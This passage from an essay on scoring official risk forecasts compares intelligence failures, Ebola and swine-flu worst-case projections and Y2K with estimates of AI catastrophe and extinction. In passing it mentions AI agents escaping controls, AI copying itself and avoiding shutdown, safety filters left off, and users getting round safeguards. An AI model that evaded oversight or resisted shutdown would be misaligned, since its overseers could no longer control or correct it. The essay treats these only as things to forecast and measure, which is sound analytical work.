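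If Kaufmann is right, the secret estimate should have been sounder than the public claims, whereas Jervis's explanation implies that the estimate itself was wrong. Each is right about some of the claims. The agencies judged that Saddam was unlikely to attack the United States unprovoked, while President Bush and his officials spoke as though he might do so at any time, which supports Kaufmann. But the secret estimate also wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and Jervis points out that only a few scattered individuals anywhere doubted that Iraq had them. One was President Chirac of France, who remarked that intelligence services tend to "intoxicate each other".

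FPRI takes a middle position, that pressure from officials changed the estimates. It dates the change to the summer of 2002, when analysts had to answer the same questions so many times that they suspected someone wanted a different answer. The Senate committee and the Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence that pressure had altered the analysts' judgements, though pressure of this kind would leave few traces. The chemical estimates suggest that both the analysts' own error and pressure mattered. Before 2002, analysts already wrongly suspected that Iraq had kept some weapons, and they then raised the upper limit of their estimate fivefold without new information.

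A government that wants better AI estimates would respond differently to each diagnosis. Scoring forecasts and making analysts test alternatives would help with the errors Jervis describes, but not with a minister who quotes only the alarming half of a sound assessment. A scorer therefore has to record the claims of ministers and chief executives separately from what their experts wrote. One of the Butler review's main recommendations was that the Joint Intelligence Committee should stop issuing public estimates. That would keep the analysts from becoming advocates, but it would leave outsiders with only the minister's version.

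Kaufmann's signs are useful for AI, with some adjustment. The first is weak, because disinterested experts disagree so widely about AI that almost no claim falls outside their range. The second, a pattern of worst-case claims, is better. The British documents scored earlier do not seem to show one, since they erred in both directions. The fourth, circular reasoning, already appears in the British cyber centre's test of whether attackers were using AI effectively. Kaufmann wrote only about exaggeration, but all four signs apply equally well to understatement. For example, a developer that accepts one reassuring test but demands three repeats of an alarming one is also using a double standard.

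### A shock, and claims of an AI race

*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer who disclaims expertise, suggests that a serious but limited AI disaster might empower people whose plans are only loosely related to it. The essay's precedent is the September 2001 attacks, which had nothing to do with Iraq. They strengthened a faction that already wanted to overthrow Saddam, because the faction's general worldview seemed to fit the attacks. The public and many experts then deferred to officials whose evidence was secret.

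The analogy is plausible, though it rests on a single case. A commenter on the essay offers a smaller example. The Chinese company DeepSeek succeeded with relatively little computing power, which was arguably a reason for tighter American controls on chip exports but probably helped opponents of those controls. Scorers can look for similar reactions in official estimates. After an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, officials have good reason to raise their estimates of AI hacking and of agents escaping controls. If they also raise their estimate of AI-assisted bioweapons and cite only the breach, they are responding to the mood rather than to evidence about bioweapons.

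The Bulletin article warns against claims that a country is losing a race. Besides the missile gap, it cites the Manhattan Project. Fear of a Nazi atomic bomb drove many of the project's scientists, but Germany decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort. The article accepts that the scientists were right to urge the project on in 1942, given what they knew. This concession is important because it distinguishes a mistaken belief from an unreasonable one.

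The article then criticises talk of an "AI gap" with China. It argues that America and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips, high-impact research and AI talent. It also argues that software makes such fears worse because countries can fake progress and rivals can't easily check it. Khrushchev's missile claims are a good precedent for such faking. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs, and in June CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

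The reassurance about China has held up less well. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model that came close to one of OpenAI's best. A lead in 2022 did not imply a lead in 2025, and the article warned against complacency, but a reader who took it as a reason to stop watching would have been surprised.

Claims about a gap often compare unlike things. In the missile debate, politicians compared the number of missiles the Soviets might build with the number America had firmly planned. Someone who compares a rumoured Chinese model with an American one already on sale makes the same mistake. Outsiders can easily compare released models properly by giving them the same tests. Claims about next year's models, such as "China is about to overtake us" and "China is years behind", are equally hard to score unless they include a date, a named test and a probability.

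### The problem of choosing failures

The missile gap and the Iraq estimate illustrate how official estimates can go wrong. But they are famous because they were so wrong, so they can't be used to judge how often estimates fail. Audits of ordinary intelligence forecasts are much better evidence of that, and in Canada those forecasts had a good average record.

Studying only failures can also mislead readers about their causes. If analysts also reason from thin evidence and old assumptions when their estimates succeed, these habits alone do not explain the failures. The missile estimates include one such success. In June 1961 the same agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. Satellite photographs strongly supported that figure in September, when the ICBM estimate collapsed. They also showed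 that Soviet planners wanted more medium-range missiles than the agencies had supposed. Jervis suggests comparing the agencies with informed observers who have no access to secrets, as a better test than counting successes and failures. The expert panels allow a similar comparison for AI if they and the governments answer the same questions.

Underestimated threats are just as easy to find. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. According to a study Jervis cites, the agency missed the signs of large-scale enrichment because it was so sure that the Soviets were short of uranium. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies thought Iraq was further from a nuclear weapon than it was, and inspectors then discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. In both cases the analysts had a firm belief and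 discounted evidence against it, as they did in the two overestimates.

Officials who had missed the Soviet bomb in 1949 later overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles, and officials who had missed Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 overestimated it in 2002. The essay on Iraq and AI suggests that the second error was partly an overcorrection for the first. Two pairs of errors are too few to establish this, but they fit Tetlock and Mellers' argument that agencies respond to blame by changing how readily they raise an alarm.

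A government can also exaggerate one threat while neglecting another. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failure* (2002), Joseph Cirincione argues that partisan pressure in the 1990s inflated the danger of missile attack, and that missile defence therefore got about $8 billion a year while efforts against terrorism with weapons of mass destruction got $1.7 billion. In February 2001 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that he feared a major terrorist attack on American interests within 12 to 24 months, and one came seven months later. His warning specified an event and a deadline but no probability, and it was one item in a long list.

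## Worst-case projections and warnings that changed the outcome

The missile and Iraq estimates were wrong about what an adversary had or planned. Two well-known health projections missed by at least as much, but officials treated them as *worst-case scenarios*, which are projections of what could happen under bad assumptions, published for planning and not as the expected outcome. When the outcome falls far short of such a figure, the assumptions may have been too grim, the warning may have led people to prevent the harm, or the figure may have been sound and the worst case did not happen.

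### The Ebola projection of September 2014

In September 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, projected about 550,000 Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after allowing for unreported cases. Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, who made the projection in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, multiplied the first figure by 2.5 to get the second. They derived this factor by comparing the number of hospital beds that their model implied were in use in late August with experts' estimates of the real number.

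The projection assumed no additional interventions and no changes in behaviour, such as fewer unsafe burials. Cases were doubling about every 20 days, and at that pace the total would grow almost 50-fold between the end of September and 20 January. With a doubling time of 25 days, it would grow about 22-fold. Meltzer and colleagues warned that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, but theirs ran for nearly five.

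CDC published the figure of 1.4 million alongside a better scenario, in which the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment units or otherwise isolated by late December. It added that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments delivered the help they had promised.

Most of this was missing from the headlines. The New York Times replaced its headline *Ebola Cases Could Reach 1.4 Million in 4 Months, C.D.C. Estimates* (2014) after about five hours with one saying that CDC had projected "best and worst outcomes". Sheridan (2014) reported that infections "could skyrocket to 1.4 million", but called this a worst-case scenario in the same sentence. By 19 November, CDC's director, Tom Frieden, was saying that the agency no longer expected the projections to come true (Stobbe, 2014, *US official drops worst-case Ebola estimate*).

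CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the projection with reported cases at the end of December. The table adds the earlier comparisons that CDC staff published, all without the correction for unreported cases.

| Country and date (2014) | Projected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia, 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September | 1,505 | 1,620 |
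| Liberia, 31 October | about 23,000 | 6,525 |
| Liberia, 27 December | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

The projection for Liberia was 28 times too high by late December, while the one for Sierra Leone was too low. Sierra Leone exceeded its "worst case" despite a large international response, so that projection was not the worst that could happen. CDC's model extended a trend, and calling the result a "worst case" hid the possibility that the trend might get worse.

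Other modellers made similar errors. Chretien and colleagues reviewed 66 studies in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* and found that 18 of 22 forecasts that assumed no further action had overestimated the number of cases. The forecasts were reasonable for several weeks ahead, but the average percentage error grew by 29% with each additional week. Forecasts that assumed some slowing of growth had errors about 90% smaller. All 22 forecasts concerned the same epidemic, so they are much weaker evidence of a general bias than forecasts of 22 separate outbreaks would be.

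CDC's own reviews were more favourable. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues described the first estimates as a worst-case scenario and said they had helped persuade officials to increase aid rapidly. They also acknowledged that people unfamiliar with modelling had struggled to interpret the estimates and their assumptions.

### The swine flu figure of July 2009

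On 16 July 2009 Sir Liam Donaldson, England's Chief Medical Officer, gave reporters a figure of 65,000 possible UK deaths from swine flu, the highest of several. In a BBC blog post, *Time for concern, not panic*, Walsh (2009) explained that the figures were planning assumptions for the health service, not predictions. If the disease killed 0.1% of patients, 3,100 people would die if 5% of the population fell ill, and 19,000 if 30% did. With 30% ill, there would be 65,000 deaths only if the disease killed about 0.35% of patients.

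By 18 March 2010 the UK had recorded 457 deaths. The highest figure was about 140 times that number. The lowest figure, 3,100 deaths, is more informative because nobody presented it as the worst case, yet it was still nearly seven times the recorded number.

British officials were used to even larger figures. Their general plan for a flu pandemic assumed a "reasonable worst case" of up to 750,000 deaths, with half the population ill and 2.5% of those people dying. A planning text published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) called this combination "relatively unlikely" and said that the figure ignored any response, so it was not a forecast. Another text from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) said that significantly worse pandemics were possible.

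Walsh predicted that headline writers would choose the biggest number, and they did. The Times first presented the upper limit as a minimum, reporting that "at least" 63,000 people would die. It then changed this to "up to", a correction recorded by the blog Avian Flu Diary (2009). The Independent was more careful in *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*, explaining in the text that the figure was a reasonable worst case.

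The government soon lowered the figure. BBC's *Swine flu death estimate lowered* reported a new worst case of 19,000 deaths, and in October the UK government (2009) told planners that evidence from Britain and the southern hemisphere's winter justified another reduction. Vaccination began on 21 October, about seven weeks after the first reduction in September, so vaccines cannot explain that reduction. Antiviral drugs may have saved some lives, but the figure seems to have fallen mainly because the virus was milder than officials had feared.

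In the official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine (2010) judged the government's response "proportionate and effective" and most press reporting highly responsible. She found that ministers had expected too much of modelling in the early weeks, when data were scarce, though the models became extremely accurate later. She also noted that officials facing uncertainty tend to assume the worst case and spend accordingly. They could instead plan for the most likely outcome and change course if necessary, and she wanted ministers to choose deliberately between the two approaches.

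The 65,000 figure gave planners a number to prepare for. By August every region of England and Wales had plans to manage that many deaths, whereas in May some areas were still struggling to plan for 55,000. But the public also wanted to know how likely that many deaths were.

### How to make a worst case checkable

A scorer cannot grade "up to 65,000 deaths" as a forecast, because it gives no probability. The statement would be true whether 457 people died or none did. Even 80,000 deaths would not have clearly refuted it, since officials accepted that deaths could exceed the reasonable worst case. Treating the figure as the expected number of deaths would produce an enormous error, but nobody had claimed that 65,000 deaths were expected.

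A publisher can make a worst-case projection scorable by stating the probability of exceeding the figure, for example "there is a 5% chance of more than 65,000 deaths by next April". Across many such projections, about one outcome in twenty should exceed the stated figure. If none of 60 independent worst cases is exceeded, the figures are probably too high, because that would happen less than 5% of the time if the stated probability were right.

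This test is slow, and it ignores how far below the figure each outcome falls. The *quantile score* uses that information too. If Q is the figure that a forecaster gives a 5% chance of being exceeded, and x is the outcome, the penalty is

0.05 × (Q − x) if x is below Q, and 0.95 × (x − Q) if x is above Q

Raising Q by one death adds 0.05 to the penalty if the outcome is below Q and subtracts 0.95 if it is above. A forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by honestly reporting the figure they believe has a 5% chance of being exceeded. With 457 deaths, the penalty is 3,227 for a Q of 65,000 and 227 for a Q of 5,000. If 20,000 people had died, the penalties would have been 2,250 and 14,250. An agency that always gave a very high number to protect itself from blame would therefore build up a poor record, as would one that always gave a reassuringly low number.

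A single figure still leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Publishing the death tolls that had a 50%, a 10% and a 1% chance of being exceeded would have conveyed more of it, and would also have given headline writers figures other than the maximum to use.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A *self-defeating forecast* is a warning that looks wrong afterward because it prompted people to prevent the event it predicted. This is a serious problem for scoring. It also provides a convenient excuse, since anyone whose prediction of disaster fails can claim to have prevented it.

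The Year 2000 computer problem is the standard example. Many programs stored years as two digits and might have read "00" as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. On 1 January 2000 there were scattered faults but no general breakdown. Programmers who had worked on the repairs took this as proof that they had succeeded, while sceptics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

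Comparing countries helps test these explanations. Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less than the United States or Britain, yet had no obviously worse trouble. Suppose one country repairs 95% of its faulty systems and another repairs 50%. If they started with equally many faults, the second should have ten times as many failures. If it doesn't, either it had far fewer dangerous faults to begin with or most of the faults were never very dangerous.

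The first explanation works better for Russia, which depended less on computers, than for Italy or South Korea. Countries that started late also benefited from earlier work elsewhere, because software companies sold corrected versions everywhere and engineers had learned which systems needed attention. The comparison is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, that power grids would fail and economies would collapse, but much weaker evidence that banks wasted money by repairing software that calculated interest by date.

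### Testing a forecast of "no further action"

The Ebola projection is easier to test because CDC stated its condition, which was that nobody would do more than was already being done. CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) later described the projection as showing what could happen "if nothing were done". That is slightly different, because Liberia had already declared a state of emergency in early August and the model started with some patients already in treatment units.

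One test is to compare the forecast with what happened before new measures could take effect. In mid-September the projections were 9% too high for Liberia and about 7% too low for Sierra Leone, so the model described the early trend well. This test covers only about two weeks, though, so it is weak evidence of whether the trend would have continued until January.

A second test is to put the measures people took into the model and see how much of the shortfall they explain. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, did this for Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. They estimated that isolating patients, together with safe burials and reduced contact, prevented about 9,100 cases. Their refitted model gave about 6,200 cases with these measures, and so about 15,300 without them. CDC's original projection for the same date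 was 23,000.

Isolation and care after 23 September therefore explain only a little over half of the gap. The remaining 7,700 projected cases must have another explanation, such as changes in behaviour before that date or a projection that was too steep. Even the estimate of 9,100 depends on the model's assumptions about how much isolation reduces transmission, and the modellers work for the agency whose forecast they were checking.

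The timing also makes it unlikely that the published warning turned the epidemic around in Liberia. CDC released the projection on 23 September, but its figures show weekly cases in Liberia peaking in mid-September. Nyenswah, Kateh and colleagues (2016), in *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015*, put the peak in early October, which would still have left very little time for new aid to arrive. They think no single factor explains the recovery, and cite government leadership, burial teams and communities' own efforts alongside foreign help. People stopped touching each other, and handwashing stations became common.

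The treatment units that American soldiers built in response mostly came too late. Stars and Stripes, citing The New York Times, reported that the 11 units treated only 28 patients and that nine never had any. CDC's claim in *Ebola in West Africa* that its worst-case scenarios "helped stimulate a massive global response" may well be true, but it doesn't show that the response was decisive. Some of the aid probably helped more in Sierra Leone, where the epidemic lasted longer.

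Publishers can make such checks easier by issuing two forecasts, one assuming nothing more is done and one assuming a named plan goes ahead. A scorer then scores only the forecast whose condition came true. The CDC nearly did this in 2014, but it gave no probability for the epidemic's course without further action.

### When a warning is worth acting on

A warning can be worth acting on even if the event is unlikely. The earlier rule for developers' safeguards counted their cost only when they proved unnecessary. If a precaution instead costs C whatever happens, and would prevent a loss of L from an event with probability p, it pays when

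p > C / L

For cheap precautions the two rules give almost the same answer.

If the precaution costs £2 million and the loss would be £100 million, C/L is 0.02, and a 10% warning is well worth acting on. Acting on 100 such warnings costs £200 million and prevents about ten losses, worth £1 billion. In the other ninety or so cases, no loss would have occurred anyway. A newspaper could truthfully report that officials were wrong nine times out of ten and wasted £180 million, although the policy saved five times what it cost.

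Precautions rarely work perfectly. If one prevents only a fraction e of the loss, the threshold rises to C / (eL). In this example, a precaution that works half the time would be worth taking only if the probability of the loss were above 4%.

The swine flu response can be checked in the same way. It cost £1.2 billion, according to Williams (2010), more than half of it for preparations such as vaccine contracts and stockpiles. If preventing a death is worth £1 million, for illustration, then 65,000 deaths are a loss of £65 billion and C/L is about 0.018. A 2% chance of 65,000 deaths would have justified the spending if it could have prevented all of them, or a 4% chance if it could have prevented half. The eventual total of 457 deaths doesn't show whether the decision was right, and nobody can judge that without a published probability.

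### Telling sound warnings from inflated ones

The cost-loss rule gives officials an easy defence, because they can describe any failed warning as a sensible precaution against an unlikely event. A scorer can test this defence by pooling many warnings that had the same stated probability. Suppose an agency issues 50 independent warnings of 10%, and at most one of the events happens:

| True frequency of the events | Expected number in 50 | Chance of one or none | Does the precaution pay if C/L is 0.02? |
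|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3% | Yes |
| 5% | 2.5 | 28% | Yes |
| 2% | 1 | 74% | Breaks even |
| 1% | 0.5 | 91% | No |

One event or none would be strong evidence that the agency had inflated its warnings. But acting on them could still have been right, because the precaution is worth taking even if the true frequency is 5%, half the stated figure. The spending decision depends most on whether the frequency is 2% or 1%, and telling those apart would take many hundreds of warnings.

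The pool must include every warning the agency issued, not just the ones people remember. The scorer also needs outcomes that the precautions could not change. Evacuating a coast does not stop a hurricane from reaching it, so a scorer can count hurricanes rather than deaths. Precautions against an epidemic change the epidemic itself, so a pool of prevented epidemics would look exactly like a pool of false alarms. Cyber attacks fall in between, since better defences stop many attacks from succeeding but do less to stop attackers from trying. Counting attempts would therefore be a fairer test than counting successful attacks.

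### When a restricted AI model causes no disaster

If AI developers restrict a model as a precaution and no disaster follows, the restrictions may have prevented one, or there may never have been a threat. Programmers who worked on the Y2K bug in 1999 faced the same problem.

As with Anthropic's risk labels, a few years without a disaster barely help to distinguish these explanations, but an unrestricted model's record would help much more. Suppose the threat is real and an unrestricted model has a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year, which restrictions cut to 2%. The chance of getting through five years without a disaster would then be about 90% for a restricted model and 33% for an unrestricted one.

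Nobody should release a dangerous model to test a warning about it, but unrestricted models sometimes become available anyway. Once a company publishes a model that anyone can download and modify, others can remove its safeguards. If that model is as capable as an earlier restricted one and causes no serious harm over several years of wide use, the earlier threat was probably smaller than feared. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with Italy. The delay may have given defenders time to repair software or screen orders for dangerous materials, so a harmless release two years later does not show that an immediate release would have been harmless.

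Safeguard failures also provide evidence about the size of a threat. Anthropic's filters that block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months on its contractors' platforms, and when it later searched for malicious use, it found no clear cases. This is slight evidence against a large threat, but contractors who are paid to rate answers are probably much less likely to attempt an attack than the people the filters are meant to stop.

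Records of blocked attempts would be more useful. If a developer believes that about five serious attackers a year will try to misuse its model, and its monitoring detects 80% of attempts, it should find about four a year. If both figures were right, it would find none less than 2% of the time. But the attackers may have stayed away because they knew about the safeguards, in which case the restrictions worked without leaving any record. The developer would need other evidence that attackers were interested, such as police investigations or attempts to use rival models.

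Researchers could measure how the restrictions affect people who do attempt an attack by running a trial like the 2025 one with novices in a laboratory, comparing the restricted model, an unrestricted one and the internet alone. If both AI groups did equally well, the restrictions would be preventing little, either because the model gives no useful help or because users can get round the safeguards. Researchers could tell which by comparing both groups with the internet group. If the unrestricted group did much better than the other two, the unrestricted model would pose a real danger in the hands of anyone who attempted an attack. The developer could then combine that result with its estimate of the number of attempts to forecast how much harm the restrictions prevent.

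## Estimates of catastrophe that cannot be checked in time

Scorers can find out whether an agency exaggerates by comparing many of its warnings with what happened. They cannot do this for human extinction, which can happen at most once. The most serious claims about AI are therefore the hardest to score, although governments and companies may have to act on them.

### How many forecasts it takes to tell small risks apart

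Suppose one forecaster gives every disaster on a list a 5% chance and another gives every one a 1% chance. If n independent disasters all fail to happen, the evidence favours the lower forecaster by a factor of

(0.99 / 0.95)ⁿ

A single forecast with no event shifts the odds by only about 4% in favour of a forecaster who says 1% over one who says 5%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 73 such forecasts, because (0.99/0.95)⁷³ is about 20. If 1% is right, the chance of 73 forecasts passing without an event is only 48%, and a single event would shift the odds by a factor of five towards the 5% forecaster.

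For any higher estimate p and lower estimate q, the number of quiet results needed is ln 20 / ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)):

| Estimates compared | Forecasts with no event needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 14 |
| 5% and 1% | 73 |
| 3% and 0.38% | 113 |
| 1% and 0.1% | 332 |

Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which can be collected for burglaries or hospital infections. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to score the forecast. Anyone who checks a forecast of extinction will find that it did not happen, so the lower estimate will always look better.

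### The estimates people have given

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked its participants for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give the spread of answers:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
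| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

If people are still here in 2100, that fact will favour the superforecasters' median over the experts' by a factor of 1.03.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate of the probability of extinction from any cause was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement about AI is probably about how fragile civilisation is. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

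The format in which people are asked for an estimate can affect the answer more than who is asked. A commenter on the institute's announcement cited a survey of the public in which asking for odds ("1 in ...") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee guessed that it was weaker among tournament participants, who had thought about the subject or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two medians for AI.

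No government body appears to have published a probability of AI-caused extinction in its own name. In October 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science said there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts thought it very unlikely. Individual officials have given their own estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15% and called herself an optimist, which Narayanan and Kapoor say left experts bewildered.

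Two company heads have also given numbers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk of xAI said in March 2024 that he would probably agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10% or 20% for AI ending humanity. Both were speaking for themselves. Neither gave a date, and Amodei's wording could cover many outcomes short of extinction.

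### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They start from political legitimacy, arguing that a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a bare probability is not a reason. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a personal record of good judgement, but they argue that none of these can justify an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

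Past cases help in estimating a risk when they resemble the event being estimated. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and the choice of dataset might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can show whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

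A good theory can support an estimate when there are no past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an asteroid would have to be for the dust from its impact to ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an estimate of how much computing a human-level machine would need, based on the assumption that it needs about as much as a brain. That assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control of the machine.

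That leaves personal judgement, which a track record could support. They object that skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to an event so unlike an election, that the wait is too long, and that exaggerated estimates of rare events barely affect ordinary scores. They illustrate the last point with two forecasters who face events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities and report them, except that one never goes below 1%. They calculate that a scorer would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure of ranking them correctly by log score, and a trillion by Brier score.

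Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which events happen swamps the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel. Let ε be the 1% floor. The better forecaster's average lead in log score is then about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of that lead is also about ε²/4. A 95% chance of finishing ahead takes roughly

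1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000 questions

The Brier score needs a similar number of questions. The forecasters differ only on the 1% of questions with a true probability below 1%, so a scorer who asked only those would need about a thousand. A weather service or a large insurer could manage that, so Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "empirically undetectable" is too strong as a general claim. It still holds for AI catastrophes, because nobody has a thousand questions about them that can be settled.

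They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament gives this some support, since about 42% of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

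They also argue, less convincingly, that the log score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily that an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of a range. The best report is the mean. If someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, the mean is 0.37% and the median 0.1%. The mean looks high, but it is also the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so reporting it is not exaggeration.

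They object that readers mistake a figure for extinction for the output of a validated method. In a preface to the 2026 repost, they say they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

### Whether a government can do without a number

The most important reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still use one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) considers the proposal that societies should make themselves robust against every shock instead of estimating which ones are likely. It argues that robustness is expensive, so someone has to set priorities, which takes at least a tacit judgement of probability. By the cost-loss rule, if a government turns down a £1 billion precaution against a £1 trillion loss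 and believes the precaution would work, it is acting as though the chance of the loss is below 0.1%.

This is correct, but a stated number is no more accurate than an unstated one. Stating it lets other people dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor propose choosing policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Repairing insecure software meets that standard, but halting the development of stronger models does not, because it would be a serious mistake if the risk were 0.001% and might be well worth doing if it were 10%. The government still has to make decisions like that, even though the right choice depends on which estimate is correct.

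Narayanan and Kapoor resolve such cases by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict AI. That is a principle about liberty, and someone who thinks companies need permission to impose a risk on everyone else would put the burden on the developers. The unreliability of the estimates favours neither side. A reader of the essay made much the same point, asking why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The reader also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor confidently predict that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself an untested forecast.

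Another reader argued that even better forecasts of AI risk would not show how much a new law would change it. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action and so show what would happen if nobody did anything. An estimate of AI risk cannot, because AI exists only through human action, and companies make their models controllable partly because customers want that. A figure of 3% therefore already includes the effect of some unknown amount of safety work, and a minister cannot tell from it what the law would add. Forecasting the risk both with and without the law would help, but at most one of the two forecasts could ever be tested.

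Some participants doubt that the size of the estimate matters much. In a later study that brought together sceptics and people worried about AI risk, one sceptic said policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. On that view, the two groups could agree on much of policy without agreeing on a probability, although the argument does not extend to estimates as low as one in a million.

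### Near-term questions that divide the camps

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, but scorers can look for earlier events that would count for or against it. But questions with clear answers tend to be less relevant. In 2024, for example, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, with parity defined by performance in graduate examinations. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little for policy.

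Karger and his co-authors propose a measure for choosing better questions. Forecasters estimate the chance of catastrophe X if an earlier event A happens, and again if it does not. The *evidence ratio* is

|mean P(X given A) − mean P(X given not A)| / average spread of forecasts within each case

The ratio is high when the answer to question A would change people's estimates a lot and bring them into closer agreement. It is near zero for the result of a baseball final. The event also has to be reasonably likely. A nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly change everyone's view of the risk of nuclear extinction, but it will almost certainly not happen, so a question about a small naval clash may be more useful.

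The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach on AI in April and May 2023 and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, argued and forecast for eight weeks. The worried participants worked a median of 31 hours and the sceptics 80. Both groups estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused these changes. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after GPT-4.

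The participants also searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

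Near-term questions can be expected to narrow the gap only a little because participants' changes of mind, like a developer's revisions to an honest rating, should average zero in advance. In one of the institute's illustrations, a worried participant at 25% would fall to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not, which still averages 25%. If a sceptic also gives the event a 20% chance, the sceptic's average does not move either, so the expected gap does not change. A near-term question can be expected to bring the camps together only if they disagree about the near term, and in this study most of their disagreement was about what happens after 2030. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

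The group was small, and the institute chose its members because they disagreed, so other people might find better questions. Still, the result suggests that a good public record of forecasts to 2030 would not settle most of the argument about 2100. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, giving 40% and 30% chances that AI would do severe harm, including outcomes well short of extinction.

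Success on near-term questions may also be a poor guide to who is right about distant ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND survey of methods, drafted mainly by language models and reviewed by researchers, warns that a forecaster can be well calibrated on a precise question about next year's test scores and badly calibrated on when machines will match human intelligence. On short-term questions, forecasters can draw on knowledge of current trends and soon learn of their mistakes. Forecasts for 2100 depend on theory, and forecasters get no such feedback on them. The survey also finds no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, relative to superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting.

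Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more, if anyone, because trained forecasters had beaten specialists in earlier research. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament has since weakened that argument, because superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the settled questions.

### Scoring people on how well they predict each other

*Reciprocal scoring* replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. In Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's version, organisers randomly assign highly accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the median of the other's estimates, so a prediction about 2100 can be scored within days. If the teams cannot collude and have no shortcut for guessing each other's median, each team's best strategy is to work out the most reasonable answer and assume that the other team will do the same.

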